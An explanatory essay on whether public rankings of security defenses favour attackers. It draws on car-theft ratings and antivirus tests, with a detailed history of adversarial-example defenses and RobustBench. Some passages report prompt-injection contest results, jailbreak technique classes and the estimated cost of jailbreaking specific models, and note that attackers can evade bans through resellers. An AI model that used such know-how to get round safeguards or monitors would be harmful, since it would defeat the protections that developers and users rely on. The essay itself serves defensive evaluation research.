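# Public leaderboards for security defenses: do they favor attackers?

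## How a public ranking of defenses works

A public leaderboard for security defenses is a table, open to anyone, that ranks products, models or methods by how well they withstand a set of attacks. A defense is any measure meant to stop an attack, such as an antivirus scanner, a filter on incoming messages, an image classifier built to resist doctored pictures, or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle a website uses to try to tell people from programs). A defense that an AI developer puts around a model to prevent its misuse is usually called a safeguard. Buyers can use these leaderboards to choose a product, and researchers can use them to see which ideas withstand attack. Attackers can read them too, so people disagree about whether publishing them helps defenders or attackers.

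### The assumed attacker and the score

A test of a defense begins with a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, abilities and resources. Tests of image classifiers, for instance, often let the attacker change every pixel, but only by an amount too small to alter what a person sees. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against jailbreaks, which are inputs with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It assumed an attacker who sends a single prompt and cannot see the model's inner workings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, a claim that a defense works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

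The threat model also limits what readers can conclude from a score. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material a model reads so that the model acts against its user's wishes. Contestants saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have either advantage, so the results are closer to an upper bound on what a one-turn attack could do than to a forecast of what happens in practice.

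That contest used the simplest score, the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that get past a defense. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or roughly 3% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and sorting the models by this rate gives a ranking.

For classifiers the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still labels correctly while under attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers, give the strict version. An input counts only if the classifier gets it right under every change the threat model permits:

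robust accuracy = share of inputs x, with true label y, for which f(x + δ) = y for every permitted change δ

Nobody can try every change δ on a classifier of realistic size, so testers run attacks that search for a damaging one and count the inputs for which the search fails. A search can miss a damaging change that exists, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes a defense look better than it is.

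Random testing would be even worse, because it can easily miss a rare fault that an attacker would search for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

Some rankings use other scores. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, orders AI safeguards by what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. Maple and colleagues measure a resilience gap, which is the share of acceptable answers without attack minus the share under attack. On average, their eight systems gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain prompts and 18.65% of attacked ones, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. A filter that blocks everything or a model that refuses every request would do perfectly on all these scores, so Maple and colleagues want readers to look at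 a system's capabilities alongside its safety scores.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most rankings need a fixed attack set, a list of attacks that the organizers choose before they test a defense and do not change in response to it. The attacks may be finished objects, such as malware files or prompts, or programs that follow a set procedure to compute a new input for each defense. Either way, every defense faces the same test, and other laboratories can repeat it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) says that published results on machine-learning defenses are routinely impossible to compare because reliable benchmarks are lacking and each team relies on its own assumptions and methods. A fixed set is the obvious way to make those results comparable.

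An adaptive attack is designed or revised to target a particular defense. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without such attacks to be "of very limited utility" because existing attacks, with their default settings, were developed against existing defenses. A new defense may stop them by accident, for instance by hiding the gradient an attack uses to find inputs that fool the classifier, even though those inputs still exist. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add that the attacker's computing budget should not be artificially small, and they object to the habit of testing language-model defenses on old collections of prompts that worked on earlier models.

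Adaptive attacks make defenses hard to compare, though, because each defense faces a different attack and its score depends partly on the attacker's skill and the hours spent. A low success rate may mean that the defense is strong or that the tester didn't try hard enough. NIST calls for both standardized benchmarks and tests in which researchers try to break their own proposals, and concedes that the second is difficult and slow.

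Relying on the fixed set of attacks alone risks overfitting, where a defense scores well on the tested attacks without gaining matching protection against others. Even without cheating, a developer who submits a defense, sees which attacks got through, fixes those and resubmits will climb the table whether or not the fixes work against other attacks.

### What a ranking can make public

"Publishing a ranking" can mean any of four things, and the argument about attackers comes out differently for each.

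| What the public can see | Use to an attacker | Use to a defender |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the defenses | Choose the weakest target | Choose a product; press makers with low scores to improve |
| Results attack by attack | Choose the class of attack that works on a given target | Find the hole to repair |
| The attacks themselves | Copy them, including against products outside the ranking | Rerun the test; repair the flaws behind the attacks, or merely tune to the list |
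| The workings of the defenses | Prepare an adaptive attack in private, with no limit on tries | Copy sound ideas; discover unsound ones early |

Organizers can release any of these without the others. Maple and colleagues report that role-play attacks, template attacks, and attacks that wrap a request in a rigid format succeeded most often, but they withhold the prompts. JailbreakBench, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), publishes a collection of jailbreak material alongside its leaderboard. If organizers publish attacks before entries close, developers can tune their defenses to the current test. Publishing them afterwards can't change scores already awarded, but it still lets anyone copy the attacks.

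The oldest argument is about revealing how a defense works. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for a military telegraph cipher, which Petitcolas (2023) lists in an encyclopedia entry, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. One is that the system must not need secrecy and that the enemy could steal it "without causing trouble"; another is that its users can easily change the key. The rule drawn from this, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system."

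Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning. A defender may keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A random number drawn anew for each input can meet both conditions, but a fixed random quantity added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output he expected from the one he sees.

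Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to assume that attackers know how their defense works, but not to publish the design. It applies to the defense rather than the test, so an organizer can keep the test attacks secret without violating it.

The field has relied mostly on experience to judge whether openness about a system's workings helps security. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use game theory to argue that it does. They grant that published flaws can guide attackers. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine, and a closed system takes more effort. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from finding a flaw than well-meaning ones do, so they are more willing to make that effort, and closed systems attract a larger share of them. Given enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an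 open one. The proof assumes that malicious and well-meaning hackers are equally skilled and that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems without effort. The argument gives designers a reason to open up their systems, but the model does not cover publishing a list of test attacks.

### A ranking turned upside down

A ranking can mislead. Suppose, for example, that an organizer publishes ten attacks of the same class and ranks defenses by the share they block.

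Defense A recognizes only those ten attacks, so it scores 100%. Defense B is not tailored to the list but blocks any attack of the class with probability 0.7, so it scores about 70%. B could tie with A only by blocking all ten, which happens with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so A will almost certainly rank above B.

Now 100 new attacks of the same class arrive. A blocks none of them and B blocks about 70.

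| | Ten published attacks | 100 new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defense A blocks | 10 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Defense B blocks | about 7 (70%) | about 70 (70%) |

The ranking reversed the correct order for anyone who faces new attacks. Defense A also fails Kerckhoffs's test, because an attacker who learns how it works can beat it with any attack outside the ten. If the organizer had published only the ranking and kept the ten attacks secret, A's maker would have had no list to memorize.

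A still has some value, because many attackers copy what they find, and the published list is the easiest thing to copy. If a share q of the attacks a customer meets come straight from the list and the rest are new, A blocks a share q of all the attacks and B blocks 0.7, so A is the better purchase when q is above 0.7. How badly the ranking misleads therefore depends on who is attacking, which a table of scores doesn't show.

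B's score holds for new attacks as well as old ones, but B still offers little protection against a persistent attacker. B stops a single attempt 70% of the time, so it stops five independent attempts in a row only about 17% of the time (0.7^5). An attacker with five tries therefore gets through at least once about 83% of the time. To limit that attacker to a 10% chance of success, a defense would have to block about 98% of single attempts.

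Real attempts are not independent. If all five are variations on one idea that B detects, the attacker's chance can stay at 30%. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 83%. A system that locks an account after two suspicious attempts can lower the attacker's chance by preventing further tries.

By the same arithmetic, 100 independent attempts at the contest's 0.5% success rate would succeed at least once about 39% of the time; at 8.5%, at least one would almost always succeed. This is only a rough guide, because those rates average over easy and hard scenarios and over contestants of very different skill. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an earlier contest, where most of the AI agents tested had broken their policies on nearly every behavior after roughly 10 to 100 attack queries per behavior. Ranking defenses by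 single attempts or by what a persistent attacker eventually achieves can produce the same order but give a buyer very different ideas of how safe the top defense is.

Critics hold that a public ranking built on a fixed, known set of attacks favors attackers, because defenders tune to the test and attackers learn where to attack. Supporters hold that open comparison favors defenders, because it exposes weak defenses and gives their makers a reason and the means to fix them. Others would keep the ranking public but hide the attacks, or replace them often enough that tuning to the old ones no longer helps.

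## Three positions on ranking defenses in public

In March 2019 Thatcham Research, a British organization that tests cars for insurers, began publicly rating the security of new cars. Its testers looked in particular for weakness to the relay attack, in which thieves extend the radio signal of a keyless car's fob to open and start the car while the fob is still in the owner's house. Thatcham Research's *Five of the 11 new cars launched in 2019 rated Poor* (2019) lists five cars as Superior, five as Poor and one as Unacceptable. The Poor cars would have rated Good without their keyless systems. In the same announcement, an adviser at the Association of British Insurers predicted that publicity would spur carmakers to act quickly. Knight's *Is your new car safe?* (2019) quotes the head of the carmakers' trade association, who called the ratings "a signpost to thieves."

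Both may have been right, because publicity can push carmakers to improve security and guide thieves to easier targets at the same time. The dispute is over which effect is larger, and whether an organizer can get the first without the second.

### The case that rankings favor attackers

Critics of fixed public rankings rely on four premises:

1. The defender commits first. A maker has to finish a product and ship it, and attackers can then study it and choose their response.
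2. Attackers need only one success, while the defender has to stop every attempt.
3. Passing a known test costs less than being secure, so makers who compete for places in a table will tend to settle for passing.
4. Published weaknesses show attackers where to aim.

If these claims hold, a fixed public ranking improves defenses' scores more than their security and makes attacks easier to plan, so attackers gain more from it than defenders do.

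The security engineer Ross Anderson puts numbers on the first two premises in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagines a software product with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year, 10,000 times as many, finds about 10,000 bugs but has only about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his inputs yield the lower figures, which strengthen his point.)

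Anderson also mentions ways around this problem. For example, many bugs may share a single fix. If half of them are of one type, changing programmers' tools might remove that half all at once. The second premise is therefore strongest where a defense can fail in many unrelated ways.

The attacker's advantage can even be reversed. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* is an interview with Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard. Gleave worked on attacks against machine learning for a decade and for most of that time thought the problem was unsolvable. He now believes that defenders have the advantage in one task, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns. An attacker needs only one wrong label to beat an image classifier, but to get extended help from a language model, the attacker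 has to keep it cooperating over thousands of words without any monitor noticing. Because the defender needs to catch the attacker only once, a monitor with an independent 10% chance of catching each of 20 steps would let only about 12% of attempts reach the end.

The car ratings illustrate the third premise, because a carmaker could earn the same credit with the weaker of two remedies for the relay attack. The stronger remedy is a radio technology that accurately measures the distance to the fob. The weaker one is a fob that switches itself off after lying still for a while. Harding (2020), in *Keyless car theft*, reports that these fobs took from two to 15 minutes to switch off, and that Thatcham's test set no limit on the delay. Thatcham's chief technical officer called the fobs a good fix but not a solution. They protect a car parked on the driveway overnight better than one in a station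 car park whose owner has just walked away.

Critics of antivirus tests describe something similar. *Anti-malware testing undercover* (2017) complains that most testers of protection against exploits (attacks that use software flaws) rely on Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made attacks. A product can score well by recognizing Metasploit even if it has no general ability to detect exploits. *AV Testing Exposed* asks who benefits when vendors tune their products for tests instead of for customers' computers.

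In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied defenses for image classifiers and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs careful tuning to the defense it targets. Even if an organizer adds adaptive attacks to the fixed list, the list will therefore leave out the attack that a serious opponent would use. Nasr and colleagues extend this complaint to language models.

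### Two complaints that can come apart

The claim that defense makers overfit to the test often appears in the same sentence as the claim that attackers use the results as a roadmap, but either can be true without the other.

Suppose an organizer publishes its attacks in advance, and every maker overfits its product to them and scores 100%. The scores then don't help buyers choose a product or attackers find a weak one, and the products may be no safer than before.

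If the organizer keeps the attacks secret, tests each product once and publishes only the ranking, makers cannot tune their products to the attacks. Overfitting therefore does not distort the ranking, but the ranking still shows attackers which product is weakest.

The two complaints partly conflict, because the more overfitting distorts a ranking, the less the ranking helps attackers choose a target. In the earlier example, defense A had memorized ten published attacks and defense B had not. An attacker who trusted the table would have gone after B, even though B was much stronger against new attacks.

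Overfitting distorts the top of a leaderboard more than the bottom, however. A product that fails attacks its maker could have prepared for is probably weak against others too. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI treats failing its tests as evidence of weakness but does not treat passing them as proof of security. Because attackers mostly look for weak products and buyers mostly look for strong ones, overfitting makes the rankings less reliable for buyers than for attackers.

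The remedies also differ. Keeping the test attacks secret or changing them often makes overfitting harder, but attackers can still see the ranking. An organizer who worries that attackers will use the ranking as a roadmap has to withhold or delay results.

### The case that rankings favor defenders

Supporters start from the market for security products. Their argument has three premises:

1. Buyers who cannot judge security will not pay extra for it, so makers have little reason to supply it.
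2. Open comparison lets buyers reward the better makers, and it embarrasses the worse ones into improving.
3. Determined attackers can test products for themselves, so a ranking adds little to their knowledge.

They conclude that publication gives defenders information they badly lack and gives attackers information they mostly have.

The first premise comes from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons," or bad used cars. Anderson applied it to security in the same paper as the million-bug example that critics use. He imagines 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who assume even odds will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come onto the market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. The good cars stay unsold, although buyers would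 have paid $3,000 for any car they could recognize as good.

Security products look alike to most buyers too. A maker that spends more on protection can't charge more for it, so a cheaper, weaker competitor can undercut it. Secrecy makes this worse. Several carmakers would not tell Harding what technology protected their cars, saying that disclosure might put products and customers at risk, which left buyers unable to compare the cars' protection.

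A trustworthy inspector can undo the collapse. Owners of the best cars benefit from getting them certified because they can then sell at full price. Buyers then assume that uncertified cars are worse than average and offer less for them, so the owners of the next-best cars have a reason to seek certification too. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (2023) finds that in theory this completely reverses the market failure, since everyone except the owners of lemons is willing to sell. A public ranking can do the inspector's job for a whole market at once, including for makers who would rather not be ranked.

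Something like this happened with the 2019 car ratings. The first version of the table, which Knight reproduces, rated the Porsche Macan Poor. Within days, the bad public grade had led Porsche to tell Thatcham about a motion sensor in the car's fob, a fact buyers could use, and Thatcham raised the rating to Superior.

The supporters' argument depends on the inspector being right. In Anderson's example, a certificate is worth $2,000 to the owner of a lemon. If he can get the lemon through inspection for less than that, he will, and once enough lemons pass, buyers can no longer trust a certificate and the price falls back toward $1,000. Overfitting therefore threatens the supporters' argument, because a ranking that makers can easily game will not support a market for real security.

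Anderson also had doubts about inspectors, because of who pays them. Under the Orange Book, the American criteria for secure computers, the government evaluated products it relied on. Under the later European scheme and its international successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, so vendors could shop around for the one that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and thought the system had failed in every one. A ranking whose organizer charges the entrants could fail in the same way. Thatcham's ratings, by contrast, are based on work it does for insurers, who paid out a record £376 million for car theft in 2018 and so have reason to want accurate results.

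Another objection is that Akerlof's model doesn't fit security, because his sellers know what they are selling. The blog Financial Cryptography (2006) calls security a "symmetrically insufficient market," in which the makers lack information as well as the buyers. It instead compares security to the economist Michael Spence's theory of signals, in which employers want candidates with degrees, and candidates get them, whether or not a degree reveals anything useful about the person. On this view, a high ranking could become something everyone wants even though nobody can tell what it means.

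If makers don't know how good their products are, though, they can learn from a test too. *Anti-malware testing undercover* criticizes Metasploit, but it also reports that large tests sometimes expose bugs that neither the vendors' quality teams nor their customers had found.

For the second premise, supporters can quote Hawes (2006), who wrote in *Respecting the testing* that competition for good test results "feeds development and innovation" and that published results let users demand better products. Hawes worked for Virus Bulletin, which runs such tests, so he was not a neutral source.

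The cars provide some evidence. About a year after the weakness received wide publicity, Harding asked the makers of 33 car brands what they had done about it. Two had fixed their whole range, 12 had fixed some models, 14 had done nothing and five did not answer. Thatcham Research's *Improving trend, but more work to do* (2020) covers 13 new cars and reports progress. Toyota, whose Corolla had been rated Poor in 2019, now had a model rated Superior, while models from Mazda, MG, Subaru and Vauxhall failed the relay test.

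It is hard to say how much of the improvement publicity caused. Some carmakers had fixed the flaw before the first ratings appeared. Police and ministers were also pressing the industry, and Thatcham was due to add the weakness to its formal assessment of new vehicles in January 2021. The continued rise in car theft doesn't prove the "signpost" complaint right, because vulnerable older cars were still on the road and neither Harding nor Thatcham presents evidence that thieves consulted the ratings.

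The third premise is much older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked several of England's most respected locks, and some people worried that discussing this openly would teach burglars to do the same. Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them." They compared the discussion to reports on adulterated milk, which had taught customers a good deal but told milkmen nothing new.

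They offered no evidence about what burglars knew, and Hobbs had locks of his own to promote. A later edition of the book adds that he took sixteen days to pick one of the locks, made by the firm of Bramah. Few burglars could have run that test. Malware writers can test more easily. *Repercussions of dynamic testing* (Schouwenberg, 2008) points out that they can try new files on websites that run many antivirus scanners at once. Some defenses, such as CAPTCHAs, are open to anyone's experiments by design, and the P in CAPTCHA stands for "public." Attackers gain more from a ranking when the same information is harder to get without it.

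### What a roadmap is worth

Suppose four products protect equally attractive targets and one of them is weak. A trial is an attempt long enough to find out whether a product is the weak one. Attackers without a ranking try the products in random order, so they are equally likely to reach the weak one on the first, second, third or fourth trial:

average number of trials = (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5

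An attacker with an accurate ranking needs one trial. The ranking saves 1.5 trials on average, so it is worth the resources those trials would have taken.

The ranking saves an attacker almost nothing if a trial means uploading a file to a free website, but more than a month if a trial takes three weeks of a specialist's time. Both kinds of trial exist. According to the notes to Gleave's interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-defended AI models.

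Failed attempts can also be risky for attackers. Suppose each one carries a 30% chance of getting them caught. Without a ranking, they reach the weak product uncaught only about 63% of the time, while with one they go straight to it. If the risk per failure is 1%, they get there about 99% of the time anyway, and the ranking hardly matters. FAR.AI describes would-be misusers of AI similarly. People whom one model refuses will probably try others, and the outcome depends on whether they find a weak model before their attempts get them noticed.

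FAR.AI's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much its leaderboard could save such a person. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put the average cost of finding a reliable jailbreak at about $58 for the weakest of four models and $278 for the next. They found none for the other two, where they estimated the cost at above $14,000. An attacker with the same tools but no ranking might try the models in random order and give up on each after $300. If finding each jailbreak cost exactly the average, this attacker would spend about $370 before succeeding, compared with $58 for one who used the ranking to start with the weakest model.

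Saving about $310 is unlikely to decide whether anyone attempts a serious crime. Making fewer failed attempts on well-monitored models might matter more, though Gleave considers account bans weak for now because resellers make it cheap to get a new account.

How much a ranking helps an attacker also depends on how common weak products are. With one weak product among n, a ranking saves the attacker (n − 1)/2 trials on average. In a large market where a share w of the products is weak, it saves about 1/w − 1. According to Harding, 92% of the keyless cars that Thatcham and the German automobile club ADAC had tested were insecure in 2019. If those cars were typical, a thief choosing at random would need about 1.09 trials on average, and a list of insecure models would save less than a tenth of a trial.

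If carmakers repaired all but 10% of their models, the same list would save an attacker nine trials. When a ranking leads most of a market to improve, it becomes more useful for finding the remaining weak products, although there are far fewer of them to attack. Organizers who publish when nearly every product is weak give attackers little help at first, but they may need to be more careful later.

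The example leaves out attackers who cannot choose which product to attack. Someone who wants one particular company's files has to face whatever product that company uses. The ranking doesn't help them, though results for each attack might. The example also assumes that attackers keep trying until they find the weak product. If they do, its customers suffer with or without a ranking, and publication changes only how much effort the attackers waste finding it. Publication creates additional victims if needing less effort tempts people who would otherwise have given up, and it spares some if customers leave the weak product or its maker fixes it in time.

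### The case for changing the test

People who hold the third position agree with the critics that a fixed list of attacks encourages makers to tune their defenses to it, and with the supporters that buyers need a way to compare defenses. They blame the fixed test for the tuning, because makers can tune only to attacks that they can learn about and that will still count in the next scores. They conclude that organizers should keep the ranking public but hide the attacks, renew them, or hire staff to devise new ones against each defense.

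Hiding is the easiest of these, but it makes the results harder for outsiders to check, and Hawes insisted that tests be transparent, verifiable and accountable. The maker of a defense that scores poorly also needs to know which attack succeeded in order to fix the weakness. Timm and colleagues compromised by publishing a redacted report and sending the full version to AI developers, who could fix the problems.

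Renewing the test keeps it closer to what attackers are currently doing. Thatcham promised that its car rating would "evolve over time and close loopholes as they appear." But scores from different years then mean different things, and somebody has to supply the new attacks.

That last requirement caused a dispute in 2006, when the American consumer organization behind *Consumer Reports* had 5,500 new virus variants made to test antivirus products. Hawes reported fears that the variants would escape, and held that creating viruses was never justified. He pointed out that specialized laboratories could answer the same question with retrospective tests, which test an old version of a product against real viruses that appeared after it. Those viruses are new to the product, and the tester doesn't have to create any.

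FAR.AI's method offers another inexpensive way to renew the attacks used in a ranking. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 known jailbreak techniques that combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, and drew 1,000 combinations at random. They adapted most of the techniques instead of copying published prompts, because they expected AI developers to have already patched the exact wording of widely shared ones. An organizer could draw a new sample for every round. A developer would then gain little by blocking last round's combinations one by one, but could earn a better score by defending against the underlying techniques. All the attacks would still come from the same 67 techniques, so a good score would be little evidence that a defense could stop an attack built on some other idea.

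Having people carry out the attacks comes closest to what a capable opponent would do, and if Tramèr and colleagues are right, automation can't replace them. But this is slow, and it again makes defenses hard to compare because they face different attacks. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of the first version of its leaderboard, so Gleave presents the test as a minimum that any released model should meet.

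All three measures are aimed mainly at overfitting. They do much less to keep the ranking from serving as a roadmap for attackers, because any accurate public ranking shows which product is weakest, even if the attacks used in testing are secret or new. An organizer could give makers time to repair their products before publishing the results, but buyers would keep choosing the weak ones in the meantime.

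Publishing only the names of products that pass does not solve this problem. By the same reasoning as in the market for lemons, attackers will assume, just as buyers will, that a tested product missing from the list has failed.

A less direct channel might work better. Thatcham had assessed new cars for insurers since the early 1990s, long before it published the consumer ratings, and insurers used its assessments to judge how risky each model was. Buyers of an easily stolen car could then face a higher premium without seeing a ratings table. A thief could ask for a quote too, but a premium combines theft with every other risk, so it reveals little about which cars are easy to steal. Buyers can't tell from it what is wrong with the car, either.

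### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and the answers may differ from one kind of defense to another.

1. Do defenders overfit? If protection against the tested attacks carries over to new ones, the critics lose their third premise and a ranking can do the inspector's job in the market for lemons. If it doesn't, buyers pay for a badge, and the case for hiding or renewing the attacks becomes much stronger.

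2. Do attackers use published results? The critics need evidence that attackers changed their targets or methods because of something a tester published. It isn't enough that they could have done so, since attackers with cheap trials can do without the help.

3. Which side exploits publication faster? Anderson argued in 2002 that under idealized assumptions openness helps attackers and defenders equally, so much depends on how real cases depart from them. Speed of repair is one likely difference. Harding found that owners of older keyless Land Rovers could not get the new protection at all, whereas the operator of an online AI model can change its safeguards for every user at once.

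4. Can a ranking inform buyers without informing attackers? A buyer choosing among products and an attacker choosing among targets both want to know the order, even if the organizer keeps back everything else.

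## Do image-classifier defenses that top a ranking withstand new attacks?

Over the years, many defenses for image classifiers have scored well and then failed. In 2013, researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers have since proposed many defenses and tested most of them on the same few public image collections. A popular one is CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 tiny color pictures of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and trucks. The usual threat model assumes that an attacker knows everything about the classifier and can shift every color value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

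That is enough to reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures from 94.78% to 0.0% on RobustBench.

Most attacks use the classifier's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Such an attack changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the error, then recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping the total change within the permitted limit.

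### Defenses that passed their makers' tests

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, which try to recognize doctored pictures and reject them. The ten came from the first seven papers to propose detectors. Six worked much less well than their makers believed, even against attacks that ignored the detectors. Attacks tailored to each detector beat all ten. Against those attacks, five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

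One of the ten defenses shows how large the difference can be. Its makers attacked an ordinary classifier, collected the doctored pictures, and trained a new classifier to put such pictures in a separate class. When Carlini and Wagner trained it on a strong attack, it caught 98.5% of new pictures doctored in the same way. When they then aimed the attack at the new classifier itself, the attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before.

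A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defense was claimed, without mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of it. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. On their own, the six kept a robust accuracy between 0% and 9%.

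A defense can hide its gradient in several ways, sometimes without its maker intending it. Some defenses round every color value to one of a few levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Other defenses add randomness, which makes the gradient point somewhere different each time, or pass the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use. In each case the attack stalls and the tester counts the picture as safe, but an attacker who estimates the gradient another way can still find a change that fools the classifier.

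Athalye and colleagues list signs that should make a tester suspicious of a defense's score. One is that an attacker who knows less about the classifier does better than one who knows everything. Another is that random guessing finds damaging changes that a gradient attack misses. A third is that a defense still scores well when the attacker may change a picture without limit. Every attack should succeed under those conditions, so the defense has probably stalled the attack.

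By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with adaptive tests, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, and they got around all of them. Most of the defenses added no robustness. Their makers had often borrowed an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defense without working out how to change it for their own. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the makers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the makers of all thirteen defenses. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

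The results of ten out of ten and thirteen out of thirteen are not failure rates for defenses in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and took only one when two shared the same idea, so variations on an old, sound method had little chance of being selected. The defenses' makers had also measured the scores that later collapsed. The collapse shows that a maker's own test is weak evidence, even when the maker tries to attack adaptively, but it doesn't show how well a ranking run by someone else would hold up against new attacks.

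### The method that held

Two of the nine defenses from 2018 did not hide their gradients. Both used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked pictures. In its best-known form, the trainer looks for the classifier that minimizes the average damage from the worst permitted change δ to each picture x with true label y:

minimize over classifiers f: average over (x, y) of [maximum over permitted δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)]

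In adversarial training, the trainer repeatedly attacks the current classifier and trains it on the resulting images, which in effect trains it against an adaptive attacker. The failed detector's makers instead trained it on a fixed set of images they had prepared by attacking a different classifier.

Athalye and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47% for this defense on CIFAR-10 and found no reason to dispute its developers' claims. RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%. Years of new attacks have therefore lowered its score by about three percentage points, while other defenses of the same age fell to zero.

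### A standard attack and a ranking built on it

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to make testing depend less on the tester's skill. They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* could get the evaluation wrong, and blamed attacks that have to be tuned by hand for each new defense.

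The scale of a classifier's internal scores can be enough to spoil a robustness test. Multiplying all the scores by the same large number leaves every decision unchanged, but it can make the classifier so confident that a computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a published classifier with almost no usable gradient for this reason. When they divided its scores by a constant, the gradient came back and the measured robustness dropped.

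Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack programs with no settings to tune. Three use gradients. The fourth searches at random and uses only the classifier's outputs, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. A picture counts toward robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. All but two scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

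RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The organizers run it themselves, and entrants have to publish a paper describing their method. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defense that tend to make gradient attacks fail without adding much robustness:

- classifiers whose gradient is generally zero
- classifiers that behave randomly
- classifiers that run an optimization of their own on each picture before labeling it

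They also mark a result in the ranking as potentially unreliable if the random search lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, because such a drop probably means something is wrong with the gradient. They added this warning because of k-Winners-Take-All, a defense designed to disrupt gradients. Its makers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack cut that to 18.50%, and 30 repeats of the random search cut it to 7.40%. On a different classifier with the same defense, an attack that Tramèr and colleagues tailored to the defense left a robust accuracy of 0.16%.

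A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score from any accepted test, whoever ran it. The leaderboard ranks entries by this figure, so a researcher with a better attack can move a defense down the table long after it was added.

RobustBench is a good place to look for the harm that critics of public rankings predict, because its rankings and attacks are public and anyone can download many of its classifiers. Developers can run the full evaluation themselves before submitting a defense.

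### The leading scores

The table shows the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 among defenses published by the end of each year. The scores are the best known figures in RobustBench as of April 2026, so they reflect later attacks.

| Published by the end of | Leading robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
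| 2024 | 73.71% |
| April 2026 | 73.71% |

The top-ranked defense still mislabels more than a quarter of images under attack, although it labels 93.68% correctly when there is no attack. When Croce and colleagues described the ranking, the best entries all used adversarial training with improvements such as more data. The current leader was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Most of the gain since 2018 seems to come from using adversarial training, a sound method, on a larger scale.

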